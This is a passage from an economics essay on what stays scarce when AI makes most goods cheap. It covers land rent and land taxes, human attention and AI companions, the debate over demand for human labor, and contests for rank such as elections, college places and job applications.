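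A fixed quantity alone does not guarantee a lasting rent either. Song shows that if better technology gets more and more output from the same stock of chips while demand stays fixed, the rent on the chips falls almost to zero. But if total output has a hard limit and people still want more, the rent persists. Land can behave either way. Taller buildings fit more homes on the same plot, just as better software gets more out of the same chip, but a height restriction or a small beach sets a hard limit.

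The model leaves out construction and migration and includes only one fixed-supply good, so it can't describe a city like San Francisco in detail. It also leaves out status, though people who want a better address than their neighbors may keep bidding after they have all the living space they can use.

### Why ownership matters

High rents hurt tenants, but someone who owns an average share of the land receives about as much rent as they pay. In Song's model, once people have bought their machine-made goods, each person's share of the use of land is

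(1 − *δ*) × share of spending power + *δ* × share of land owned,

where spending power excludes income from land, and *δ* = *β*/(*β* + *γ*) is the part of their remaining budget that people devote to land.

Suppose there are 100 people and *δ* is one half. A surgeon with 3 percent of the spending power and no land gets to use 1.5 percent of the land. A pensioner with 0.2 percent of the spending power and 2 percent of the land gets to use 1.1 percent. If everyone instead owned an equal 1 percent of the land, the surgeon's share of its use would rise to 2 percent and the pensioner's would fall to 0.6 percent. Sharing out the land would make access to it less equal, because the pensioner's land had made up for his low income.

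If the surgeon had started with 5 percent of the land, the same reform would have cut her share from 4 percent to 2. Song's simulations show both patterns, using an inequality scale where 0 means that everyone has the same access. Equalizing land ownership lowers inequality from 0.23 to 0.12 when the people with the most spending power also own the most land, and raises it from 0 to 0.12 when they own the least. Redistribution would therefore work better if the same people ended up with both the AI wealth and the land. San Francisco seems to be moving in that direction, as people with AI money outbid everyone else for houses.

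### Could people find substitutes?

Robots might make building very cheap, but this would help residents only if the rules let builders add more homes. Suppose an apartment sells for $1 million, of which construction costs $400,000 and the land, including permission to build, costs $600,000. Robots then cut the construction cost to $100,000. If the city allows no more apartments than before, buyers will still pay $1 million and the landowner will get $900,000. If builders can add as many floors as they like, they will keep building until an apartment sells for little more than it costs to add one. Korinek notes that expensive land has encouraged land-saving inventions in the past, such as skyscrapers.

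Faster transport can do even more. The area within an hour's commute of a city center grows with the square of travel speed, so doubling the speed quadruples it. Self-driving cars help even at the old speed if passengers can sleep or work on the way. But if the new suburbs fill up, the roads get crowded and part of the gain disappears, as Hirsch described.

Working from home removes the need to commute. It helped empty San Francisco during the pandemic, and in mid-2026 more than 30 percent of the city's office space was still vacant, even as renters lined up to see apartments. Advanced AI might make such cities even less attractive. Much of the land rent in San Francisco comes from well-paid jobs nearby, and if machines did most of the work, fewer people would need to live near an employer. They would still want sunshine, sea views and short trips to see their friends. Land rent would then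 fall in business centers and rise in pleasant places, and some of today's most expensive land could become cheap.

New towns are only a partial substitute for existing ones, because much of a town's appeal comes from the people who already live there. Robots could build the houses, parks and concert halls within months, but few people want to move first. A large group of friends or a whole university might solve this by moving together, and in principle AI could make such moves easier to organize. Some places would still have no equal, since a new town that copied Venice's architecture would lack its history.

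Virtual places have no physical limit. Everyone could have a convincing sea view through a headset, and for some people that would be enough. But the companies that run virtual worlds can limit supply, and some have sold a fixed number of plots. In experiments by Imas and Madarász, people would pay much more for something that others couldn't have, so virtual addresses could stay scarce even with unlimited space.

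Farmland is the best precedent for escaping a shortage of land. Before industrialization, according to Korinek, land was the most valuable factor of production, and the amount of food it could produce limited the population. Since then, output in advanced countries has grown about twentyfold, and farming has become a small part of their economies. Fertilizer, machinery and better crops let farmers grow far more on each acre, and people can eat only so much. But land can become more expensive even as its share of a growing economy shrinks. In the 11 countries for which Knoll and colleagues have data, the average price of farmland more than doubled after inflation between 1900 and 2012.

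Residential land could follow the same path as farmland if people want only so much space and builders can provide it by building upward. The comparison applies less well to seafront plots. Farmers who run short of land can use more fertilizer, and buyers don't care which field their wheat came from, but someone who wants to live by the sea near their family has no similar substitute for land in that location.

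### Taxing the land and sharing the rent

If substitutes don't bring land rent down, a government can still change who receives it. The American writer Henry George made the best-known case for doing this in *Progress and Poverty* (1879), through a land value tax, which falls on what a plot would be worth without its buildings. The tax doesn't reduce the amount of land, whereas a tax on buildings discourages construction. Landlords can't easily pass it on to tenants, because they already charge as much as tenants are willing to pay.

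At an interest rate of 5 percent, a plot that earns $50,000 a year in land rent would sell for $1 million. If the government took $40,000 of the rent each year, the owner would keep $10,000 and the plot would sell for $200,000. Tenants would pay the same as before. In a town with 1,000 such plots and 4,000 residents, dividing the tax equally would give each person $10,000 a year. If land rents rose tenfold, this payment would too, and residents without land would gain from the rise as well as suffer from it.

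The tax has practical difficulties. Assessors must separate the value of the land from that of the building, and when Knoll and colleagues did this for whole countries, they had to allow for a land share of anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters. People who had recently paid $1 million for a plot would lose $800,000 the day the tax came in. The pensioner in the earlier example might have to sell, although a government could let him postpone the tax until he moved or died. Where planning rules allow more building, the tax also gives owners a reason to put valuable sites to better use, since they owe the same tax on an empty lot as on one with a tower.

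Even under a perfect land tax, the highest bidder gets the location. If the town had owned the seafront plot and shared the auction proceeds, each of the ten households would have received about $24,000, and the richest would still have got the plot. Like a payment to step aside, the money would matter less to the other nine under material abundance, unless they used it to bid for another scarce place.

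To keep wealth from deciding who gets land, a town can give everyone the same number of points and let them use only those points to claim it. In Song's model, this gives everyone equal access, but someone who badly wants to live by the sea can't trade with someone who doesn't care. When ten households want a single plot, equal points can't determine which household gets it, so the town would need a lottery or a waiting list. Since the households only want the plot so they can swim before breakfast, the town might do better to make it a public beach that all ten can use.

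## Would human attention and human work become the scarce goods?

Human time is scarce in much the same way as land. A day has 24 hours however rich people become, and a larger population has more hours to offer but also more people who want them. Ten households could share a public beach, but one swimming teacher could not give each of them a private lesson before breakfast. Robots could teach swimming, so the shortage matters only where people insist on a human.

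People are most likely to insist on a human when they want another person's attention. Every hour of attention one person receives is an hour someone else gives, so the average person can't receive more human attention than the average person gives. Suppose each of a town's 1,000 residents spends two hours a day watching or listening to other residents. If one popular singer gets half of those 2,000 hours, the other 999 get about an hour each. Growth in output can't give everyone in town an audience like the singer's.

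Machines can still change the total attention people give one another. Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, warned in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", because information uses up its recipients' attention. If the residents gave one of their two hours to songs and films made by machines, they would receive half as much attention from one another. But AI could also free time by taking over paid work and chores. If it freed six hours a day and the residents gave three of them to one another, the average would rise from two hours to five. Because people need sleep, the average could not rise much beyond 16 hours.

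Friendship and fame divide these hours differently. Two friends who talk for an hour each give an hour and get one back, so people who want more attention from friends can get it by giving more of their own. A singer with a million listeners can't give each of them the same attention in return. Friendship is therefore scarce but fairly easy to share out, while fame is a comparative good, and only a few people can be at the top.

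Machine-made work already competes for these hours. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) notes that an AI-generated song first entered the German charts in August 2024. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a test from later that year, in which a blogger asked readers which of 50 pictures humans had made. More than 11,000 people took the test, and the median score was 60 percent. The two pictures most often named as favorites were both made by AI. Even people who would rather give their attention to human artists may therefore often fail to do so.

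### Can AI companions replace human attention?

The shortage would matter less if people were content with attention from machines, such as AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people compared AI and human replies to accounts of personal experiences. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate, even when the human responders were experienced crisis workers and even when participants knew who had written each reply. But the replies were addressed to other people, so the study did not test how participants would feel about receiving them.

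People seeking comfort often choose a human over an AI, as *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* finds that this preference sometimes persists even when the human reply takes longer. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), people who merely suspected that AI had helped with a human's reply found it less empathic and supportive. The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Part of what people want seems to be another person's time, which an AI can't give them by wording its replies better.

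Results on loneliness are more mixed. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) describes an experiment in which 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam improved students' mood and expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that chatting with Sam didn't reduce loneliness because it gave students no chance to offer support as well as receive it.

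Other research is more favorable to chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as a human stranger did. It also raises two doubts about an experiment that appears to be the one with Sam: the students who texted each other had met briefly beforehand, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Students are also surrounded by potential friends, whereas a housebound widower's realistic alternative to a chatbot may be no company.

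Heavy use of AI companions may reduce the supply of human attention for everyone else. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented personas, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used the chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. The links were weak, and an increase of one standard deviation in intensity went with a fall of about 0.02 standard deviations in wellbeing through reduced contact. The second survey measured chatbot use and human contact at the same time, so people may have turned to chatbots because they were already seeing less of their friends. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) describes earlier research as finding that companions help some isolated users, but that heavy,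 dependent use can crowd out human contact.

If chatbots do crowd out human contact, they can leave other people worse off even when the user is satisfied. A friend or parent loses the hour that the user spends with a chatbot, and may not want a chatbot instead. Chatbots also can't help two siblings who both want more of their mother's time, because they want her attention in particular, and it is as limited in supply as the seafront plot.

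### A machine that makes everything

An economist and a philosopher have used a thought experiment to question the common expectation that machines will make people's working time worthless. They imagine an "all you can want machine" that produces goods and most services at no cost.

In the first phase, only some people have the machine. The most popular goods become free first, while other things become relatively more expensive. This resembles Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet needs as many players and as much time as it did two centuries ago, but the players' pay has to keep up with pay in jobs where output per hour has risen sharply. Concerts therefore become expensive compared with manufactured goods. Employers may well hire fewer people in this phase because labor costs more.

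In the second phase, everyone has the machine. Firms have no reason to exist, because nobody will pay for what they can get for free. Designer sneakers no longer impress anyone. But if people still want status, they will look for something that remains scarce, such as human time. A shirt that someone spent a week sewing by hand could confer status even if the machine's shirts were better. The maker already has everything the machine can make, so the customer has to offer some of their own time in return. Since the maker may not want what this customer can do, people would still need money and a labor market.

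The same arithmetic that limits attention also limits this idea. If people can pay for human time only with human time, the average person can hire no more hours than they work. Someone with ten full-time servants needs an income worth ten people's labor. The mansions that Harrod called oligarchic wealth would therefore stay out of most people's reach, unless they accepted robots as staff.

The argument is less convincing about how people would pursue status. Besides human time, headlands and Old Masters would still be scarce, and people could bid for those. They could also seek status by playing chess or gathering followers, without hiring anyone. And the pair concede that their argument fails if the machine can duplicate human beings. Still, the thought experiment shows that free goods need not end paid work, because people may want the work itself.

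### The case for a relational sector

Imas expects something similar without assuming that everything becomes free. His "relational sector" is the part of the economy where the human provider is part of what people pay for. It includes artists, tailors, teachers, nurses, therapists and waiters. One of his examples is Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas for each store. The chief executive credited small touches such as handwritten notes on cups.

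His historical argument starts with farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today. As food took up a smaller share of their growing incomes, Americans spent more on other things, and workers moved first to factories and then to services.

Such shifts can come from a price effect, in which people change what they buy because relative prices have changed, or an income effect, in which they do so because they are richer, even if relative prices stay the same. According to a 2021 paper by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, which Imas relies on, income effects account for over 75 percent of the observed change. He infers that human services could grow even if machines improved at the same rate in every sector, provided that people want more human contact as they get richer.

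Spending patterns today seem to fit this idea, but the evidence is ambiguous. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas estimates that nearly 50 million people work in the relational parts of the American economy. But people who spend more on education may want knowledge or a degree rather than a human teacher, and until recently they could hardly get either without a teacher. The move from factories to services is also hard to interpret, because services include streaming subscriptions, which involve little human contact.

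Imas cites an experiment with Graelin Mandel as direct evidence that human involvement adds value. People bid for art prints, and being the only copy instead of one of many added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print but only 21 percent to that of an AI-made one. Imas attributes the difference to people seeing anything made with AI as easy to reproduce, whatever the seller promises about the number of copies.

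This supports his claim about art and luxury goods, where buyers care about having what others lack, as they did in his earlier exclusion experiments. It is less relevant to nursing. A patient who wants a human nurse probably doesn't want one *because* other patients have robots. If the demand for human care rests on trust or comfort, it may be just as strong, but it would be easier to satisfy, since patients would compete only for the nurse's time.

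*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) puts more weight on status. It divides a highly automated economy into three parts. In the "solvable economy", machines can measure the task and do it for little more than the cost of computing. In the "verified economy", people earn money by checking what machines produce and accepting liability if it goes wrong. In the "status games economy", people trade things whose value depends on scarcity, origin and human contact.

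In that last part, inefficiency becomes a selling point. Live theater is valuable partly because it can't be scaled up and might go wrong, and pouring coffee by hand becomes a way to show care. Catalini and colleagues also predict an "intimacy premium" for workers who give one customer their undivided attention. Since machines can imitate nearly everything else, they expect buyers to demand cryptographic proof that a human was involved, and the proof itself could become a luxury. Much of this scarcity would be manufactured, since people could have plenty of beautiful scarves and still compete for the few certified as hand-knitted.

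### Do people pay for a human maker?

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of survey respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a human than for an AI-made equivalent. Chen and colleagues review experiments in which people liked the same painting less, and thought it less valuable, when they believed AI had made it. According to ProMarket, listeners who enjoyed or even preferred AI-generated music changed their minds when they learned that AI had made it.

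The premium depends on knowing who made the work. In the picture test, Chen and colleagues found that people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to think a picture was human-made if it was their favorite, after allowing for differences between people and between pictures. However much people liked or disliked AI art, between a third and two-fifths of each group chose an AI-made favorite that they believed a human had made. Without reliable labels, much of the admiration meant for human artists may go to machines. This gives some support to Catalini and colleagues' prediction about proof of origin.

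But labels did not help in an experiment where people spent real money. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a small market for computer games with 1,025 participants. Some designed games by instructing an AI coding agent over three rounds, testing the result each time. An AI also wrote a single instruction to the same agent, with no chance to test or revise. Buyers then stated how much they would pay to play each game for at least a minute instead of a plain version. In the first study, they would pay an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those designed by people. Games by professional designers and other creative workers also did worse than the AI's, though by less than the amateurs' games did.

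Conlon and Schwardmann told some buyers whether a human or an AI had designed each game, and did not tell others. Across their studies, buyers who weren't told would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games, and buyers who were told would pay 6.0 cents more. The difference between the two figures could easily be chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference. The buyers who weren't told could not tell which games were the AI's, so they had not guessed who designed each one.

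This is stronger evidence than a survey, but it addresses a narrower question than whether human work has a future. An AI coding agent also built the "human" games, and Imas and Mandel's results suggest that any AI involvement can spoil the appeal of human work. The buyers never met the designers, and the games had nothing to do with exclusivity or status. Trammell calls a good "human-intrinsic" if it counts as the same good only when a human provides it. A concert by human players qualifies, but a computer game doesn't. The experiment suggests that a human designer isn't enough to make a good human-intrinsic, but people might still insist on a human pianist.

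It also suggests that opportunities to be needed by others could become scarce. About 81 percent of the designers were at least moderately proud of their game, and 92 percent would have paid to do the design task rather than skip it, partly because they expected to earn money from the game. If buyers prefer what machines make, people can still design games for fun, but they can't all have customers who need them. Li gave a similar explanation for the students' loneliness. People may want others to depend on them, and there are fewer opportunities for that in a world with very capable machines.

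### How human work could take nearly all spending

Trammell considered the case for human work a few weeks before Imas, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He rejects it in the end, but first gives it a simple and rather surprising mathematical form. Suppose that everyone's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^−*K*) + (1 − e^−*L*),

where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods each person has and *L* is the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human services only up to 1. People can live well without any human services at all, so the formula hardly seems biased in favor of labor.

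Human hours are fixed, so *L* stays at 1 while machines produce more and more. In a competitive market, the price of a good is proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit would add. For machine-made goods this is 10e^−*K*, which falls quickly as *K* grows. For human services it stays at e^−1, or about 0.37. Total spending on each is its price times its quantity.

| Machine-made goods per person (*K*) | Spending on machine-made goods | Spending on human services | Labor's share of spending |
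|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.71 | 0.37 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99% |

When *K* reaches 10, machine-made goods provide about 94 percent of people's satisfaction and account for about 1 percent of their spending. People want hardly any more of these goods, so they bid for one another's time instead. The same process raised land rent in Song's model, but here human hours take the place of land.

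Human services are also a luxury in this example. At the prices that apply when *K* is 5, someone with less than 38 percent of the average budget buys none. Someone with the average budget spends 52 percent of it on human services, and the share rises toward about five-sixths for the very rich. If incomes were very unequal, many people would provide human services they could not afford to buy.

Total wages can rise even as labor's share of spending falls. If the economy grows a hundredfold while labor's share falls from 60 to 6 percent, total wages still rise tenfold, although workers fall behind the owners of capital in bidding for land. If labor's share rose to 99 percent instead, nearly everyone would own some of what was most in demand, since each person has 24 hours a day. Even then, people might want a famous singer's hours much more than anyone else's, and Trammell notes that a few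 top entertainers could earn most of labor's income.

### Why Trammell thinks it won't happen

Human time would compete with other scarce things for people's money. Trammell lists natural beaches, historical artifacts, uncongested routes for fast travel, patented products, new inventions that nobody can yet mass-produce, and contest goods such as arms. Neither human performances nor any of these goods dominate the economy now. Mining alone makes up 1.2 percent of American output, while wages in the arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6 percent.

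Machines could also serve desires that have no limit, such as a utilitarian's desire to create ever more happy artificial minds, or a desire for a longer life or a brain that can experience more. Even one person with such a desire could, in principle, accumulate enough capital to make labor's share of the economy negligible.

Human services also take up the customer's time, which money can't replace. Many people would rather take a self-driving car than one with a human driver, and would not switch even if the human driver were free. Trammell illustrates this by letting *L* stand for the fraction of their time that people spend on human services. Satisfaction is then

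(1 − *L*) × *N*(1 − e^−*K*) + *L*,

where *N* is the quality of what machines offer. If *N* is 1.5 and *K* is 1, a day with machines is worth 0.95 and a day with humans is worth 1, so people choose humans. If *N* rises to 2, the day with machines is worth 1.26, and nobody wants human services at any price above zero.

The switch is so abrupt because the formula leaves out boredom. Someone who has spent all week in excellent virtual worlds may badly want an evening at a human concert, even if the average hour there is less exciting. With more realistic tastes, people would cut back on human services without necessarily giving them up. They could still spend much less on them, because these services take up time that could go to more exciting alternatives. Appetite and living space are limited too, so a meal by a human chef takes the place of one that may be healthier and taste better.

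Trammell's most important argument is that new products can keep human work from absorbing most spending. Economists in Mongolia in the year 1000, when people produced mainly horses, cheese and yurts, might have reasoned that people would eventually have enough of all three, whereas a song would always take a singer's time, so the share of spending that went to songs would approach 100 percent. A thousand years later, that share is still close to zero, because people spend their money on later inventions such as cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

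Trammell writes the satisfaction from machine-made goods as *N*(1 − e^−*K*/*N*), where *N* is now the ceiling on what machines can provide. New products raise that ceiling. With *N* and *K* both equal to 10 and *L* still 1, labor's share is about 9 percent. If machine production rises tenfold and nobody invents anything, labor's share rises to 99 percent. If the ceiling also rises tenfold, the share falls to 1 percent. The share would stay at 9 percent if the ceiling rose about threefold. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly inventors can give people new things to want, and advanced AI would presumably speed up invention as well as production.

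Individual products have tended to lose market share as competitors create new ones. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today, even though nobody else can make it, because other companies created new kinds of soda as people bought more. Trammell thinks that once machines can do everything human minds and hands can, being human will protect workers about as well as being unique protected Coke. He admits that this could be wrong. People still pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch stronger programs, and perhaps no invention will ever be more entertaining than watching Lionel Messi.

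Competition for status would not protect labor's share of income either, on Trammell's account. Rich people can compete by hiring more servants than their neighbors, but they can also compete by owning a sports team, a space company or simply a larger fortune. Those who compete through investment get richer while those who hire servants use up their money, so the investors should own more and more of the wealth over time. Just two investors trying to outdo each other could be enough to push labor's share toward zero. If that happened, the richest people would go on competing indefinitely while employing hardly anyone else. The argument assumes that heirs and taxes don't deplete the fortunes.

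### What would settle the disagreement

Imas answered that his claim was more modest. He accepts that labor's overall share may fall, but expects spending and jobs to move toward relational work, and that work to remain a substantial part of the economy. He also thinks performers are too narrow a test. Much of what a teacher or nurse does today has little to do with human contact, and once machines take over those tasks, the contact will be the main thing people pay for.

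Imas also responds to the historical evidence, arguing that factories put weavers and cabinetmakers out of work when most families could barely afford a shirt or a chair and so bought the cheap one. Today's billionaires can choose between handmade and machine-made versions of almost everything, and they spend a great deal on handmade clothes and personal cooks. Trammell objected, in a comment on Imas's essay, that rich people have probably favored human services since the Dark Ages. He argued that nobody could have predicted how an American on $40,000 a year would live by studying a medieval lord with 40 times the average income, because the lord had never seen a car or a phone.

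Trammell has the stronger argument. The dispute is about what happens when the range of products expands, but a billionaire's budget only shows what people do with more money when the range stays the same. Both writers cite the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labor-intensive goods, yet labor's share of the economy has fallen as the country has grown richer. In his account, technology has lowered labor's share by more than the change in demand has raised it. Imas's modest claim could still be right, because labor's share can fall and remain large.

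Current employment can't show how large the demand for human work would be, because most of the 50 million relational jobs involve tasks that machines could not do until recently. A better test would offer people a human and a machine of equal quality at the same price and see which they chose, first when the machine was new and then after a year. Schools could try this with tutors, and cities with both robotaxis and human drivers already offer something close to this choice. If many customers stayed with the human, or would pay extra to do so, that would support Imas's view. The game experiment is early evidence for Trammell's view, but it involved a product whose maker the customer never meets.

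Such a test would still miss the effect of products that don't yet exist. To see how new products change spending, economists could compare households with the same real income in different decades and measure the share they spent on services where it mattered that a human did the work. If that share fell as new products arrived, the result would favor Trammell, even if the rich outspent the poor on these services in every decade. Time diaries would help too, because an hour spent with a machine can't be spent with a live musician, whatever each costs.

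## What happens to contests for rank and power when everyone has more to spend?

People with more money and free time can use them to compete for positions. The US House of Representatives has had 435 voting seats since 1913, while the population has grown from about 97 million to more than 340 million. A company usually has one chief executive, and only one country can have the strongest army. Some limits are a matter of choice. Congress could enlarge the House, and a university could double its intake. But each seat in a House of 4,350 would have a tenth of the voting power of a seat today, and a university that admitted everyone would no longer be selective.

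### What rivals spend on one prize

Contest theory studies people who spend resources to win something that not all of them can have. Much of economics, as Corchón notes in *The theory of contests*, instead studies people who trade things they securely own. In the standard contest model, which Gordon Tullock published in 1980, each rival's chance of winning equals their share of total spending. Someone who spends $2,000 of a $10,000 total has a 20 percent chance, and the losers don't get their money back.

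Suppose that *n* equal rivals compete for a prize worth *V*. If one of them spends *x* and the others together spend *y*, that rival can expect to gain

*V* × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

One more dollar of spending raises the expected winnings by *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)², so it pays to go on until this falls to a dollar. Since the rivals are alike, *y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, and each of them spends

*x* = (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*².

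For a prize worth $100,000, this gives:

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Expected gain for each, after spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| 10 | $9,000 | $90,000 | $1,000 |
| 100 | $990 | $99,000 | $10 |

Two rivals for a $100,000 prize together spend half its value competing for it, and ten spend 90 percent. The ten would do far better to draw lots, which would give each an expected gain of $10,000.

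If the rivals become ten times as rich and value the prize ten times as highly, they also spend ten times as much, and their chances stay the same. In the auction for the seafront plot, the winner's money went to the seller, but in these contests the rivals' money pays for speeches, tutoring or missiles, which may be of little use outside the contest. Cheaper tools don't save the rivals money. If AI cuts the price of a campaign advertisement by nine-tenths, each candidate in the model will buy ten times as many.

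Many contests also use up time. If an hour is worth $50 to each of the ten rivals, their $9,000 of effort could be 180 hours of study in total. If growth makes both the prize and an hour worth ten times as much, they still study for 180 hours. If instead the prize stays the same but machines take over their jobs, and the best other use of an hour is worth $25, they study for 360 hours.

Rivals can also use up a larger share of a prize as its value rises. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) considers a case where the cost of effort grows with its square, so each extra hour is harder than the last. Doubling the prize then doubles effort and quadruples its cost. If the prize is large enough, total costs exceed the value of everything there is to win.

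People in contest experiments tend to spend more than Tullock's model predicts. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, pooled 30 studies and found that the median excess was 72 percent. Two rivals who overspent by that much would use up 86 percent of the prize instead of the predicted half. Possible reasons include poor reasoning, misjudged odds and the pleasure of winning. Participants overspent more when they had more money to spend relative to the prize, which suggests that abundance could make contests more wasteful. But Chowdhury and Moffatt, who extended the analysis in 2017, found evidence that overspending falls again once people have a great deal.

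Outside the laboratory, rivals often spend far less than the model predicts, a puzzle known as the Tullock paradox. The political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder pointed out in 2003 that the 2000 US elections had cost about $3 billion, when the federal government was spending about $2 trillion a year. They argued that most donors give to take part in politics and don't expect to buy a policy. Even so, OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, estimated that the 2024 federal elections cost nearly $16 billion, about five times as much as in 2000, while the economy had not quite tripled in dollar terms. Looser rules on spending explain part of the increase.

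### How much does money decide?

In some contests, the bigger spender nearly always wins, and in others money makes little difference. Economists model this by raising each side's spending to a power *r* and treating its share of the resulting total as its chance of winning. If one side spends twice as much as the other, its chance of winning is about 59 percent when *r* is 0.5, 67 percent when *r* is 1 and 80 percent when *r* is 2. Two equal rivals waste more money when spending has more effect on who wins. Together they spend *r*/2 of the prize's value, which is a quarter, a half and all of it at those three values of *r*.

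In an essay for Forethought, Trammell considers the whole economy, asking how spending on contest goods changes as machines make more of them. His examples include arms, hacking and cybersecurity, legal services, marketing, religious and political evangelism, and beauty products. If only each person's share of the total matters, doubling everyone's supply of such a good halves the value of an extra unit. The price halves while the quantity doubles, so the good's share of the economy stays level if nothing else changes. Total spending on the good would instead fall by a fifth if the value of an extra unit dropped to 40 percent of its earlier level, and rise by a fifth if it dropped only to 60 percent.

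Spending on lawsuits may fall as people get richer. Trammell suggests that once both sides have prepared thoroughly, the verdict depends mainly on the evidence and the law, and further work by lawyers adds almost nothing. Military spending, by contrast, may keep rising as a share of the economy. Luck sometimes lets a smaller army win, but if both forces are enormous, luck matters less and the larger one almost always wins, so an extra unit of military power stays as valuable as ever.

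Wealth alone has not had this effect so far. The United States spent about 9 percent of its output on the military in 1968 and about 3.4 percent in 2024, though the economy more than quadrupled after inflation. The Vietnam War and the Cold War ended in between, which left less to fight over. In 2025, with Russia at war in Ukraine, NATO members agreed to raise defense and related spending to 5 percent of output by 2035. Trammell's argument concerns an actual contest between heavily armed sides, and these figures suggest that having such a rival affects military spending more than wealth does. American advertising is closer to his level case, since it has stayed at roughly 1 to 3 percent of output since the 1920s.

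### Places at selective universities

Elite American universities opened their admissions to academic merit between 1950 and 1970. The legal scholar Daniel Markovits told the Los Angeles Review of Books that the average student at the end of the 1960s would have ranked in about the top 10 percent of the class at the start of the decade. The contest had a real benefit, because the universities found better students.

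Harvard received 22,753 applications for the class entering in 2006 and 61,220 for the one entering in 2022, but it admitted about 2,000 people each time. Applications fell to 47,893 for the class entering in 2025, after Harvard started requiring test scores again, which made applying take more effort.

These figures exaggerate how much harder it has become to get into a good college, because students now apply to more colleges. Suppose 100 students want 50 places, ten at each of five colleges. If each student applies to one college and the applications spread evenly, half of them succeed. If everyone applies to all five, only a tenth of applications succeed, but 50 students still get in. The economist Caroline Hoxby found in 2009 that only about the top tenth of American colleges had become much more selective since 1962, while at least half had become less so.

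Families have spent more on preparing their children. Greg Duncan and Richard Murnane reported in 2011 that the richest fifth of American families increased their yearly spending per child on enrichment, such as books, camps and private schooling, from $3,536 in 1972–73 to $8,872 in 2005–06, after inflation. For the poorest fifth, the figure rose from $835 to $1,315. Spending by rich families grew much faster than their incomes, as it might if each step ahead cost more than the last. But some of this money bought things that children enjoy or learn from, so it isn't all a cost of the contest.

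Parents also spend more time on their children. The economists Garey and Valerie Ramey found that college-educated American mothers had increased their time on childcare by more than nine hours a week since the mid-1990s, compared with more than four hours for other mothers. They attributed the increase to competition for college places, partly because they found no similar increase among educated parents in Canada, where admission is less competitive.

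A degree has become less of an advantage for many students. The journalist Noam Scheiber writes, in a book discussed by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, that the extra pay American graduates earn over people with only a high school diploma stopped growing and then began to fall. After the 2008 recession, more graduates ended up in jobs that didn't require a degree. Hirsch described the same pattern among candidates for leadership jobs. AI tutors could give every child the kind of help that rich parents buy, and the children might learn a great deal, but the number of places at Harvard wouldn't increase.

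### Applications that cost almost nothing to write

AI has already made it easier to compete for jobs. In June 2025, the *New York Times* reported that people were submitting an average of 11,000 job applications a minute through LinkedIn, 45 percent more than a year earlier. AI tools that write résumés and cover letters were part of the reason, though one-click applications and a weak job market probably contributed. The extra applications didn't create more jobs, so the average application was less likely to succeed.

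A cover letter used to reveal something about its writer because a good one took effort. In a 2025 paper, Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied applications on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers bid for them. Employers were willing to pay more for workers whose applications closely fitted the job before tools like ChatGPT appeared, but not afterward. Using a model of the market, Galdin and Silbert estimated that if employers could learn nothing from written applications, they would hire workers in the most able fifth 19 percent less often and those in the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

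Employers respond by looking for evidence that is harder to fake. Freelancer.com offered workers an AI tool for writing cover letters, and Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye found that workers with access got more callbacks. But the link between a well-tailored letter and a callback weakened by 51 percent, and employers paid more attention to workers' past jobs. Google's chief executive said in 2025 that the company was bringing back at least one in-person interview round, partly because candidates could use AI to cheat in remote ones.

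In Tullock's model, all effort is waste, so making cover letters easier to write would at best save everyone some time. Evidence from hiring suggests some of the effort was useful, because it helped employers find able people. When AI makes that effort worthless as a signal, applicants compete on work histories, references and interviews instead. People who already have a good job can supply these more easily than newcomers.

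### When pay and property go together

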